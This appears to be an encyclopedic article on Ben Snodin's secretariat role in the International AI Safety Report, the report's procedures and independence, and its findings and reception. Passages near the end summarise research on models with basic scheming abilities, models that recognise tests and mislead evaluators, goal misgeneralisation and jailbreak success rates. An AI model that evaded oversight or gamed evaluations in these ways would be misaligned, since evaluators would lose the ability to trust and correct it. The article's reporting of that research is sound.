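# Ben Snodin and the Secretariat of the International AI Safety Report

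## What is known of Ben Snodin's role

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Ben Snodin among its contributors, as one of eight people under "Secretariat, AI Safety Institute". The secretariat organised the report's production. Most of its staff were at a UK government body, with a smaller group at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and synthesises research on what it can do, its risks and ways to manage them. The report's Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Mila.

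The public record of Snodin's part in this work consists only of that one credit and a job title in an online profile, neither of which refers to the other.

### The commission and the institute

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed there to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced systems at the time) through an independent international report. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it, and a secretariat at the UK AI Safety Institute provided operational support. Because civil servants would be supporting the scientists writing the report, Bengio thought it important that the government had agreed to give those scientists complete independence.

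The project started at Bletchley as the "State of the Science Report", according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*, and soon became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The interim report of May 2024 was Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and the full report of 29 January 2025 took the shorter title that the series still has, *International AI Safety Report*. In both editions, the secretariat's address for enquiries contains the words "State of Science", from the original name, and ends in the initials of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

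The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was a small, fast-growing research organisation within that department when work on the report began. In February 2024 its chair reported in *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) that it had taken on 23 technical researchers and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also begun to test advanced AI systems before their release. A week after the interim report came out, the institute presented it as one of its "products", alongside Inspect, a tool for evaluating the safety of AI systems. In a later account of its first year, the institute described the report as a baseline for a more ambitious goal, advance international agreement on which harms matter and which methods can detect them.

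On 14 February 2025, sixteen days after the full report appeared, the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Its website now shows the new name at the top of older pages too, such as the *Third progress report* of February 2024. This matters for dating Snodin's time there, because the new name may be used for earlier years.

### Snodin's career

Most of the information about Snodin's working life comes from Snodin's own profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, which now gives the name as Benedict Bruckamp, "formerly Ben Snodin". Snodin has a PhD in DNA nanotechnology from Oxford University and spent five years in finance as a quantitative analyst before becoming a Senior Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. According to an older version of the profile, Snodin moved to the research organisation Rethink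 Priorities in early 2022. Snodin also co-founded EA Pathfinder, later called Successif, and co-led it from April to September of that year. At Rethink Priorities, Snodin researched nanotechnology strategy and came to lead the Existential Security team, which tried to launch projects to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The job at the institute followed. Snodin then worked as a contract research engineer for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on its time horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take humans. Snodin is now a Research Scientist at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, and leads its work on model evaluations.

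Sources differ on the subject of Snodin's doctorate. A staff biography in Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* gives it as Theoretical Chemistry, after a combined undergraduate and master's degree in physics. The two descriptions are probably compatible. *Introducing Improved Structural Properties and Salt Dependence into a Coarse-Grained Model* (Snodin, Randisi and colleagues, 2015) presents a computer model of DNA that omits much of the molecule's fine detail so that researchers can simulate large structures, including DNA origami, at a range of salt concentrations. Such work applies the methods of theoretical chemistry to nanotechnology. The surname and field match, but Snodin's profiles do not mention the paper, so it is likely but not certain that this is the same Snodin.

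### The credit and the job title

The full report credits Snodin as a member of the secretariat. It lists the eight members at the institute alphabetically, so Snodin's place at the end does not indicate rank. The report gives titles for other contributors, including Sören Mindermann (Scientific Lead), Daniel Privitera (Lead Writer), and Elizabeth Seger ("generalist writer"), but it lists secretariat members only by name and institution and does not describe what any of them did.

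Snodin's credit is on the operational side of the report and does not make Snodin an author. The independent experts who wrote the report "collectively had full discretion over its content", and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. In the foreword, Bengio thanks the writers, the senior advisers and the Expert Advisory Panel for their expertise, and separately thanks the UK government for its operational support. It would be a mistake to quote the report's findings as Snodin's opinions or to assume that Snodin chose its content.

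Snodin's forum profile gives the job at the institute as "Project Manager" and does not mention the report. The name is uncommon and the institution is the same, so the credit and the profile almost certainly refer to the same person. It is less clear that they refer to the same job, because the institute had plenty of other projects to manage, including hiring researchers, building testing software and evaluating unreleased models. Snodin may have worked on the report throughout the job, or for a few months between other duties.

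Public sources link the jobs of two of the other seven people on the list to the report. *Ben Clifford*, a staff page from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies Clifford as project manager for the report presented at the Seoul summit. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025) gives Hempleman's title as International Lead of the report's secretariat. Clifford's role lends some support to the natural guess about Snodin, since it shows that at least one member of the secretariat was a project manager. Clifford and Snodin are easy to confuse because both are called Ben and both have been project managers, but the statement about the Seoul report concerns only Clifford.

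### The dates

The interim report does not show when Snodin joined, because it does not name the UK staff. Its entry for the secretariat lists only "UK Government Secretariat hosted by the AI Safety Institute" and one individual, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila. Snodin may already have joined by then, since the report also omits Clifford, who managed the project.

Snodin's own writing narrows the range a little. *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy*, a May 2023 post with Snodin as main author, set out the team's plans. Snodin's *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, dated 19 December 2023, reviewed how those plans had gone. The team had started with a longlist of around 300 project ideas, seriously considered 19 and searched for founders for four. It expected to begin supporting one founding team in January 2024. It was also moving away from this kind of work, because funding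 and suitable founders were harder to find than Snodin had expected and AI risk projects were difficult for a team of generalists to incubate. It was reconsidering its next steps. Snodin wrote as the team's leader and did not announce a departure.

By that date Bengio's commission was more than a month old. Unless Snodin held both jobs at once, which no source suggests, the job at the institute began after 19 December 2023, and others handled the secretariat's first weeks. The credit implies that Snodin joined the secretariat before the full report came out on 29 January 2025, and probably before the writing period closed on 5 December 2024. This leaves about a year in which Snodin could have arrived. The interim report came out in the middle of that period, so Snodin may have worked on both editions or only on the second.

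There is even less evidence for when the job ended. In the current profile, Snodin calls the employer the "UK AI Security Institute", a name it adopted in February 2025. This is weak evidence that Snodin still worked there after the change, because a former employee updating a profile would naturally use the current name, as the institute does above its own old pages. The publication of the full report does not provide an end date either. The UK government announced at the time that it would continue to provide the secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term international home, so the staff still had work to do. Snodin's contract with METR came after the job at the institute, but the profile does not date the contract.

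### Public statements

There is no known public statement by Snodin about the report, whether in a talk, an interview or a forum comment, and no known staff page that describes the work. The newest post on Snodin's forum profile is from December 2023.

Snodin wrote about AI risk before joining the institute, usually with many hedges. The December post treated existential risk from AI as apparently the most important area to work on, but warned that its opinions were "generally fairly low confidence". Snodin had earlier asked other forum users for the best examples of work that had concretely reduced existential risk. In a comment on some suggested examples, Snodin found it hard to tell whether they had reduced the risk at all, possibly because "I don't understand the mechanisms for a global catastrophe from AI well enough". In an exchange about advanced nanotechnology, Snodin thought the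 most likely way for it to arrive by 2040, short of truly transformative AI, was through a less powerful AI system greatly speeding up scientific research.

These remarks show that Snodin was thinking about the report's subject before he worked for its secretariat. He was employed elsewhere at the time and wrote them in a personal capacity, and none of them is about the report.

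## What the secretariat does

No source describes what any individual member of the secretariat did day to day, but the rules for the whole team are public. The UK government published them on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a 33-paragraph statement of principles and procedures that covers both the interim and full reports.

The UK government said these rules were inspired by the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. However, no government approves any part of the AI report. By contrast, representatives of 195 member states approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, in a process that typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

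### Who decides what

The secretariat runs the process, and the rules give it no decision over content. The Chair has the final decision on the report's scope, who joins the Writing Group and the content, including the final wording. The Writing Group drafts the text with guidance from senior advisers appointed by the Chair. The Panel comments on drafts in at least two meetings per report.

Official descriptions of the Panel have not always matched the rules. On its page for the interim report, the UK government described the Panel as overseeing the work, which suggests a power it did not have. In October 2025, Bengio published an update to the full report that came closer to the rules, stating that the Panel "provided technical feedback only".

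Accounts also differ on who made the rules. According to the UK government's web page for the full report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the Chair and the Panel agreed on them. Pouget and colleagues write that the UK government set them unilaterally. Going by the AI Security Institute's progress report of 5 February 2024, the Panel first met the same week the government published the rules, so its members had little time to negotiate them together. Probably the UK drafted the rules and the Panel accepted them.

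### The duties

The secretariat oversees all administrative tasks and has to ensure that the report is of high quality and on time. One publication was due in the second quarter of 2024 and another in the fourth. The interim report was on time, and the full report was about four weeks late but still ready for the Paris summit in February. Ensuring quality includes some routine work. In later publications, the secretariat and the writers thank one person for help with checking and formatting citations and another for copyediting.

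The secretariat also handles the administration of recruiting writers and advises the Chair on whom to choose. Bengio's interim report lists 16 writers, including the lead writer. The full report lists 29, including all 16 from the interim report. Advising on the choice of writers can matter more than suggesting edits to a sentence, because writers choose which studies to cite and how much weight to give them. The Chair makes the choice, and there is no public record of which names the staff suggested.

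The secretariat forms the Panel by working with the participating countries, which nominate their own members. The work is ongoing because the rules call for a review of the membership after each AI summit and nominees change jobs. In the July 2025 list of Bengio's Panel, Australia and the Philippines had no member, and four other seats, including that of the United States, had new members since January.

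The secretariat convenes the Panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. For the interim report, the Panel commented first on the scope and later on the full draft. The Panel had 32 members at that stage and 33 by the full report, so the staff probably had many comments to reconcile. The rules do not cover how to handle conflicting comments or whether the writers must answer each one.

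The staff should also meet the Chair regularly and "advise the Chair in all their duties". Those duties include settling the scope and wording, so the staff's role goes well beyond administration. Governments were more cautious when they set up a UN scientific panel on AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they wanted the UN to handle administration and logistics, not give advice or drive decisions on procedures and content.

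The rules specifically mention the secretariat's duty to advise on making the report suitable for a policy audience. The full report has a section of key findings before its executive summary, and by 18 February 2025 the government had published that summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official UN languages other than English. The key findings section and the translations both fit this duty, but no source credits the secretariat with either.

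From the start, the secretariat's job included exploring options for reports after 2024. The government hoped to announce a plan before the full report came out. Under the eventual temporary arrangement, the UK continued to provide the secretariat and Bengio stayed on as Chair for 2025.

### Review by companies and civil society

The rules of February 2024 do not mention review by outside organisations. For the interim report, Bengio kept private companies out to avoid conflicts of interest and took comments from very few civil society groups. According to a note at the end of that report, companies and civil society could now send evidence for the next edition to the secretariat's address.

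The secretariat then organised a review of the full report, according to the UK government. Bengio lists 19 reviewers from civil society, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND, and 14 from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. OpenAI was not on the list, but it reviewed the second edition. The Chair and the writers considered all the feedback and used it "where needed".

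For the second edition, in February 2026, outside specialists read early drafts, and then the Panel, the senior advisers and the reviewers from industry and civil society read a consolidated draft (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These reviewers now came from more organisations, 30 in civil society and 18 in industry.

### Ireland's dissent

When members of the Panel disagree about the content, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

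The interim report has a page near the end headed "Differing views", with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". Although the text included a statement that the future of AI was not predetermined, Seoighe thought its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

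In the second entry, Seoighe asks for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to include regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks to society. Seoighe also wanted them to cover human rights assessments made before developers build and deploy AI systems, and considered leaving these out "a significant omission".

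Both entries are in reported speech ("Noted concern that..."), so they look like a summary, perhaps by the secretariat, of what Seoighe said or wrote. No reply from the Chair appears beside them, and there is no account of what happened at the Panel's meetings or whether the Chair had to make a formal ruling.

It is hard to tell whether the dissent changed anything. The introductory page of the full report says that in most applications AI usually helps people and organisations to be more effective, a statement absent from the same page of the interim report. This could be a response to the complaint about tone, but no source connects the two. The full report's contents list has no section on education or human rights assessments, which were among the requested additions. The request about regulation was awkward because the rules require neutrality on policy, although a report can describe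 regulations without recommending any.

The full report's contents list has no "Differing views" page either. Perhaps nobody on the Panel still objected, the objections went into footnotes, or members let them drop. Much disagreement never reaches this procedure because the writers describe it in the text. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali quotes Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who worked on the full report, as finding it "quite helpful" even to lay out where experts disagree, because those areas often need more research.

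### The claim of independence

The UK government says there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the full report, which cannot be literally true. On the same page, it describes how the Chair and the writers took up feedback from industry leaders, and Bengio thanks the reviewers in his foreword for making the report more comprehensive. Governments could also influence the text through the Panel. The claim makes more sense if "influence" means control, since no company or ministry could veto a sentence, and a government's nominee who lost an argument could only have the objection printed.

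The UK government was still closer to the text than any other government. Its staff advised the Chair, including on the choice of writers, and coordinated the edits after government nominees had commented. One of the nominees for the full report was Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser in the UK AI Safety Institute's parent department. In the interim report's acknowledgements, the secretariat thanks the institute, its host, for support, comments and feedback. In the full report it thanks Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute had hired as a research director. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, Bengio also sat on its External Advisory Board with the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. None of this is evidence that anyone pressed for a change in the text, but the institute and the report were close, and keeping them separate depended heavily on the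 people involved.

The rules protect best against open interference, because one named person is responsible for the whole text, the writers' names are public, and dissenters can object in print. They are much weaker on what happens before the final version, because nobody has to publish the Panel's comments, the secretariat's advice to the Chair or the edits that followed. The commitment to an open process is also "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues".

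The rules also call for transparency about contributors' interests but set no procedure for declaring them. The interim report gives affiliations, notes that one senior adviser had since joined Meta and another the US AI Safety Institute, and marks references from AI companies with an asterisk. Some international bodies do more. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* gives the examples of the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of individual disclosure forms, and the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews confidential forms.

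The main published criticism is by Pouget and colleagues, who listed the UK's unilateral choice of procedures among the limitations of the process. They also warned that AI safety institutes, because they are government-funded, "ultimately remain subject to domestic interests and political influences". They regarded such limitations as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project, but wanted independent academics to have editorial control of its successor. They also thought that the institute's deep knowledge had helped the report significantly, and that the UN would find it difficult to match. One of the two lead authors, Claire Dennis, has the same name as a member of the secretariat in January 2025. If they are the same person, which no source confirms, the paper is less of an outside view than it seems.

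Neither Bengio nor the government is known to have replied to this criticism. In his forewords, Bengio welcomes the promise of complete independence for the scientists but does not discuss the secretariat's role in advising the Chair or handling comments.

The human rights lawyer Rachovitsa (2025) argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the UK turned away from AI safety in 2025. When the host institute changed its name, it also replaced references to "societal impacts" in its public materials with "societal resilience", and a former Technology Secretary questioned whether its staff should be researching bias or discrimination. Rachovitsa does not allege that any of this affected the report, but a few months later the second edition dropped bias from its scope, along with environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

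Bengio said that, after extensive consultation, the new edition would focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and complement other efforts, including the UN's panel. The edition also kept a section on labour markets and added one on human autonomy, which an institute concerned only with security would have had little reason to request. The overlap with government policy is therefore only weak evidence of government influence. Outsiders cannot check whether there was any, because there is no public record of who proposed the narrower scope or what the secretariat advised.

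### The team

In January 2025 the secretariat had ten members, including those at Mila, for a report with 96 contributing experts. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about the interim report, Bengio called the secretariat "incredibly well organized, agile and thoughtful". This was more a colleague's thanks than an assessment, though Bengio relied on the secretariat's work more than anyone else did.

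Public accounts describe two of Snodin's colleagues on the secretariat as project managers for the report. One is Ben Clifford, who had previously founded a startup, run sales teams and worked in product management, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The other is Jonathan Barry, one of the secretariat's two members at Mila, whom Ali names as a project manager for the full report. Barry had advised two Canadian prime ministers and two defence ministers, according to Mila's *Jonathan Barry*, and is now director of policy in Bengio's office.

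Neither account lists any tasks. The two careers suggest that the post required skill in coordinating a large group and dealing with governments more than in judging machine learning research. Snodin had the same job title at the institute but a more technical background, and may have done quite different work.

The team grew and changed after the full report came out. The table compares the full report with the two updates that Bengio and the writers published in October and November 2025, and with the second edition.

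| Publication | Staff at the institute | Remaining from the original eight | Staff at Mila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, January 2025 | 8 | All eight | 2 |
| First update, October 2025 | 9 | Lambrini Das, Claire Dennis, Freya Hempleman, Hannah Merchant | 5 |
| Second update, November 2025 | 8 | Freya Hempleman, Hannah Merchant | 5 |
| Second edition, February 2026 | 9 | Lambrini Das, Freya Hempleman, Hannah Merchant | 5 |

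Das is missing from the November list but back in February, so a gap in one list does not prove that someone had left. Snodin is missing from all three later lists, so Snodin's work for the secretariat had probably ended by October 2025, though Snodin could have moved to another post at the institute. Snodin's absence is unremarkable, since half of the original team of eight are missing from all three lists (the others are Baran Acar, Ben Clifford and Rian Overy).

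## From the interim report to the full report

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, and Bengio delivered it at the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May, about six months after it was commissioned at Bletchley. Seventy-five experts contributed to it, including a Panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

### The interim report

Bengio and the writers covered only general-purpose AI because they had little time and because this kind of AI had advanced fastest while its risks had received less study. They included models that developers could adapt to many tasks, and models that did many tasks within a single domain, such as structural biology. They excluded "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, but acknowledged that it can also cause serious harm, for example through biased hiring decisions or car crashes. A system needs far less ability to count as general-purpose AI than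 as "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical kind of AI that would equal or surpass people at almost every cognitive task.

The writers sorted the risks into three classes. Malicious use covers harm that people cause deliberately with AI, such as scams, fake pornographic images of real people, disinformation and cyberattacks. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended, such as a chatbot giving a lawyer inaccurate citations or humans losing control of an AI system. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include job losses, dependence on a few companies, rising energy use, and violations of privacy and copyright.

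All of these risks depend partly on how fast AI improves, which the experts could not agree on. Some expected slow progress, others rapid or extremely rapid progress. Each year, developers had been training leading models with about four times as much computing power and two and a half times as much data as the year before, an approach that researchers call scaling. If the trend continued, by the end of 2026 some models would need 40 to 100 times as much computing power to train as the largest models of 2023. But the experts disagreed about how much these added resources would improve what models could do. Scaling might be enough to fix problems such as factual errors, or developers might need new breakthroughs.

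The experts also disagreed about the likelihood of the most serious harms, including mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. The writers traced much of this to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those steps would work. Only part of this disagreement is scientific, and a review of AI research cannot settle the part about what governments will do.

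In a closing note, Bengio wrote that many important issues were left out or covered only briefly because of the short schedule. He wanted the next edition to draw on more research, be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were, and say more about the environment and the "AI divide" between countries.

### The full report

The full report is much longer than the interim report, with its conclusion beginning on page 214 instead of page 83. The section on the environment grew from at most two pages to about eleven. The Panel gained a member from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

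Bengio puts the number of contributing experts at 96. The listed names add up to that figure if one counts the Chair, 33 Panel members, the scientific lead, 29 writers and 32 senior advisers. This count excludes the ten members of the secretariat, so Snodin is not one of the 96 experts.

The UK government rounds the number up to 100 in its press release for the full report, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, and on its web page for the publication. According to the press release, governments and international bodies put all 100 forward, but they nominated only the Panel. The web page is more carefully worded, describing 100 experts "including" the nominees of 33 countries and organisations.

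The writers also reorganised the text. The interim report had a separate chapter on methods for assessing AI, between the chapters on capabilities and risks. The full report has three main parts, organised around the questions of what general-purpose AI can do, what its risks are, and what techniques there are to mitigate them. The third part now covers assessment methods. The full report kept the interim report's three classes of risk.

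Sections on individual risks now state what has changed since May 2024 and what policymakers would find difficult, and some list the main gaps in the evidence. The section on cyberattacks, for example, notes that researchers often lack figures for how long people take to do the same tasks, which makes it hard to judge how difficult a test is.

Bengio and the writers called the general problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a risk may arrive before they have prepared for it. As an example of a risk that arrived suddenly, the writers cited students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

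The full report adds a section on open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. One of the most capable open-weight models of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fits on a USB stick. Training a leading model is expensive (the report cites an estimate of $191 million in computing costs for Google's Gemini), so open weights let researchers and small companies study and adapt models they could not afford to build. They also let malicious users remove a model's safety restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

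According to the full report, a broad consensus had formed since May 2024 that releases of open models should be judged by their "marginal risk", the risk they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or other technology. This narrows the argument, but people who accept the measure can still disagree about how large the added risk is.

The experts still disagreed about the pace of progress. As of December 2024, the best models had reached expert level in some tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Companies were working hard on AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight, but most agents were not yet reliable enough for widespread use. If trends continued, the writers now expected some models to use about 100 times the training compute of 2023's largest models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. The 2026 figure was at the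 top of the interim report's range.

The assessment of biological weapons changed more. In May 2024 the interim report found no clear evidence that AI helped malicious users obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did, and it left out chemical weapons for lack of research. In January 2025 the full report cited experiments in which a model's plans for producing biological weapons were sometimes better than those of experts with internet access. One company had raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". However, the full report stressed that real attempts would still require substantial expertise and resources.

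### Cyber offence and loss of control

The sections on cyber offence show how quickly the evidence could change. The interim report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks. Models could hack a highly insecure website but failed at attacks that required planning over many steps.

Eight months later, Bengio and the writers described attackers as "beginning to use" general-purpose AI, with "growing but currently limited risks". They had three main kinds of new evidence:

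- In tests based on a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, OpenAI's o1 model found 79% of the software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o, released only four months earlier, had found 21%.
- Google's Big Sleep system helped to find an unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it.
- State-sponsored hacking groups had reportedly used AI to research known vulnerabilities, write scripts and help malware to avoid detection.

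The jump from 21% to 79% comes from a task in which the model can read the program's source code. Breaking into an unfamiliar network is harder, because the attacker has to explore it and change plans along the way. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the best score rose only from 10% to 17.5% between March and June 2024, and models without guidance solved nothing that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had yet broken into a real network by itself. The writers therefore left open whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

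The wording on loss of control changed more noticeably than the evidence. Both editions report that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. This last group saw it as a "low-likelihood" risk in the May 2024 edition and a "modest-likelihood" risk in the January 2025 edition.

The writers did not explain the change, and neither edition attaches a probability to the phrase or cites a survey to support it. The new wording could reflect a shift in expert opinion, or it could equally be a better description of what the same people already thought.

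The full report sets out the argument more clearly. An AI system could escape control by its own actions only if it had the capabilities to do so and used them. The report describes advances in these capabilities since May as "modest". A research organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI found that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning the pursuit of a goal by evading human oversight. The report still concludes that existing systems could not undermine human control.

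Whether a future system would use such capabilities depends largely on whether its training gives it the goals its developers intended. The writers described an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place, so the system learned to go there and ignored the coin once the researchers moved it. The writers found little evidence that this kind of error was yet a major problem in general-purpose AI.

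Some researchers also rely on mathematical models in which most goals give a capable system a reason to resist interference, since a goal is easier to reach if nobody can stop you. Both editions point out that key models treat the system's goals as if they were random, which weakens the argument. Developers have considerable influence over what a system learns, so the mathematics does not show how likely the behaviour is in practice.

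### The late note on o3

The full report missed the UK government's target of publication in the last quarter of 2024. Writing ended on 5 December, and the report was published 55 days later, on 29 January 2025.

During those eight weeks OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which performed far better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one test of abstract reasoning it achieved a breakthrough that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. The report was out of date before it was published, so Bengio added a two-page note at the front.

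In the note, Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. They suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limits through "inference scaling", or giving a trained model more computing power to work on each problem. This makes a model more expensive to use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model, R1, that showed costs could fall. Bengio drew less firm conclusions about the dangers. OpenAI had not yet released o3, nothing was public about how it performed outside tests, and he had no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments.

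The main text remained valid after the note, because the writers had already discussed inference scaling and allowed for extremely rapid progress. But the note made the slow end of their range harder to believe, and footnotes to three of the nine key findings refer readers to it.

Bengio did not say why he wrote a note instead of revising the assessments, but the review procedure may explain it. The Panel, the senior advisers and 33 outside organisations had worked on a text that covered evidence up to early December. Reopening the sections on cyberattacks, biology and jobs would have meant consulting many of them again, with the Paris summit only weeks away. The note avoided that delay, but it gave readers the Chair's interpretation of the newest evidence without the collective judgement of 96 experts. A faster review would have helped only a little, since two important models had appeared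 within eight weeks.

### Shorter updates and a second edition

Bengio decided to publish more often. In the foreword to the first "Key Update", in October 2025, he wrote that AI was moving too quickly for one report a year and that significant changes sometimes took only weeks. That update covered capabilities and their implications for several risks. A second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The writing teams were smaller, with 18 people on the first update and 13 on the second, including the lead writers.

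In January the writers had attributed progress mostly to scaling up training. In the October update, they found that many of the biggest gains came from rewarding models, after their initial training, for solving problems correctly, and from using extra computing power when the models run, which Bengio had highlighted in the note on o3. Several models had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. About half the time, the best systems could complete software tasks that take people more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. They did much worse in realistic office settings. In one customer service simulation, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks.

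Another revision concerns how far such results can be trusted. The January report treated a model learning to behave well only while someone was watching as a theoretical possibility, with little evidence on how likely it was. By October a small number of studies had documented models that recognised a test and produced answers that misled the evaluators. Most of this evidence came from laboratory experiments, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities came from tests, and a model that hides its abilities would seem less dangerous in those tests than it is.

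In November, Bengio and the writers reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year before. But the safeguards were still weak. Attackers given ten attempts to get round a model's protections with specially written inputs succeeded about half the time.

The November update also added to the section on open-weight models. These models were now less than a year behind the best closed ones, and modified versions had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. If the gap stays that small, a company that puts strong safeguards on a closed model has only a limited time before people can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Preventing misuse at the source may then not be enough, and society also needs to be able to withstand and recover from the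 harm. The update left this subject, which the report calls "societal resilience", for the second full edition, published in February 2026.

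## How the report was received

British and French ministers welcomed the full report on the day it came out. In the UK government's press release, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said it would give decision-makers the evidence they needed to seize the opportunities of AI, but safety had to be "baked in from the outset". Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, praised Bengio's team and wanted their work to continue "in the long term in the general interest". Neither minister mentioned a particular finding or promised a policy in response. Both governments had a stake in the report, since the UK had commissioned it and France was about to host the summit it was written for.

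The press release says that more than 30 countries had "mandated" the report. The Associated Press' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say* (2025) describes it as "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China" and treats this as rare cooperation between rivals. This overstates the governments' commitment, because each had nominated one person to comment on drafts and none had to agree with the result. A disclaimer in Bengio's interim report states that the text does not represent the views of the Chair or of the governments that supported its development.

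Much of the early praise from experts came from people who had worked on the report. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight in first ever independent, international* quotes two senior advisers to the interim report. The computer scientist Andrew Yao called it "timely and authoritative", and Marietje Schaake of Stanford said it brought together expert views on where AI was heading. The chief scientist of Australia's national science agency called it "brave", according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and Australia's nominee to the Panel came from the same agency. A post on the forum LessWrong called it "about as close to a statement of expert consensus as we're likely to get".

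### The comparison with the UN climate panel

The UK government and Bengio have both named the IPCC as the inspiration for the report. Like the IPCC's work, the report is meant to give governments a common account of the science before they argue about policy. Bengio approves the report's text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the IPCC's method in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

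According to Oweke, government involvement adds political legitimacy. Governments trust bodies that respond to their priorities, and they may ignore scientists who work in complete isolation from them. A government that has approved a summary also cannot easily dismiss it later. But the process takes years, and Oweke says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A report on AI would be useless on that schedule, given that the full report needed a correction before it was published.

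Requiring governments' approval also lets a reluctant one delay the text. The report doesn't need their approval, so when the United States withdrew its support from the second edition in 2026, Bengio could still publish it. But governments lose little by ignoring a report they never approved.

### Press coverage

News organisations mostly led with the dangers. The Associated Press opened with "extreme new risks", such as widespread job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok", and covered the experts' disagreements later. The Guardian's summary, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025), put jobs first and said at the top that opinion on the risk of human extinction varied. The Logic's earlier article on the interim report, *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, was drier, calling it the world's "highest-stakes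 literature review".

Some coverage confused the report with its Chair, Bengio, an easy mistake because he both presents its evidence and campaigns on the issue. When he presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February 2025, he called for stronger international regulation and said that what scared him most was "the possibility that humanity could disappear within 10 years". The report did not call for regulation, because its rules require neutrality on policy, but a photo caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) says that it "pushed for tighter regulations".

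### Critics and replies

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published the most detailed criticism of the full report's content a week after the report came out. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objected that the report treats safety mainly as a technical problem with technical solutions. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. Engineers in that field treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, the organisation that runs it and the rules they follow. A component can work as specified and still contribute to an accident, so making an AI model more reliable does not necessarily make its use safe.

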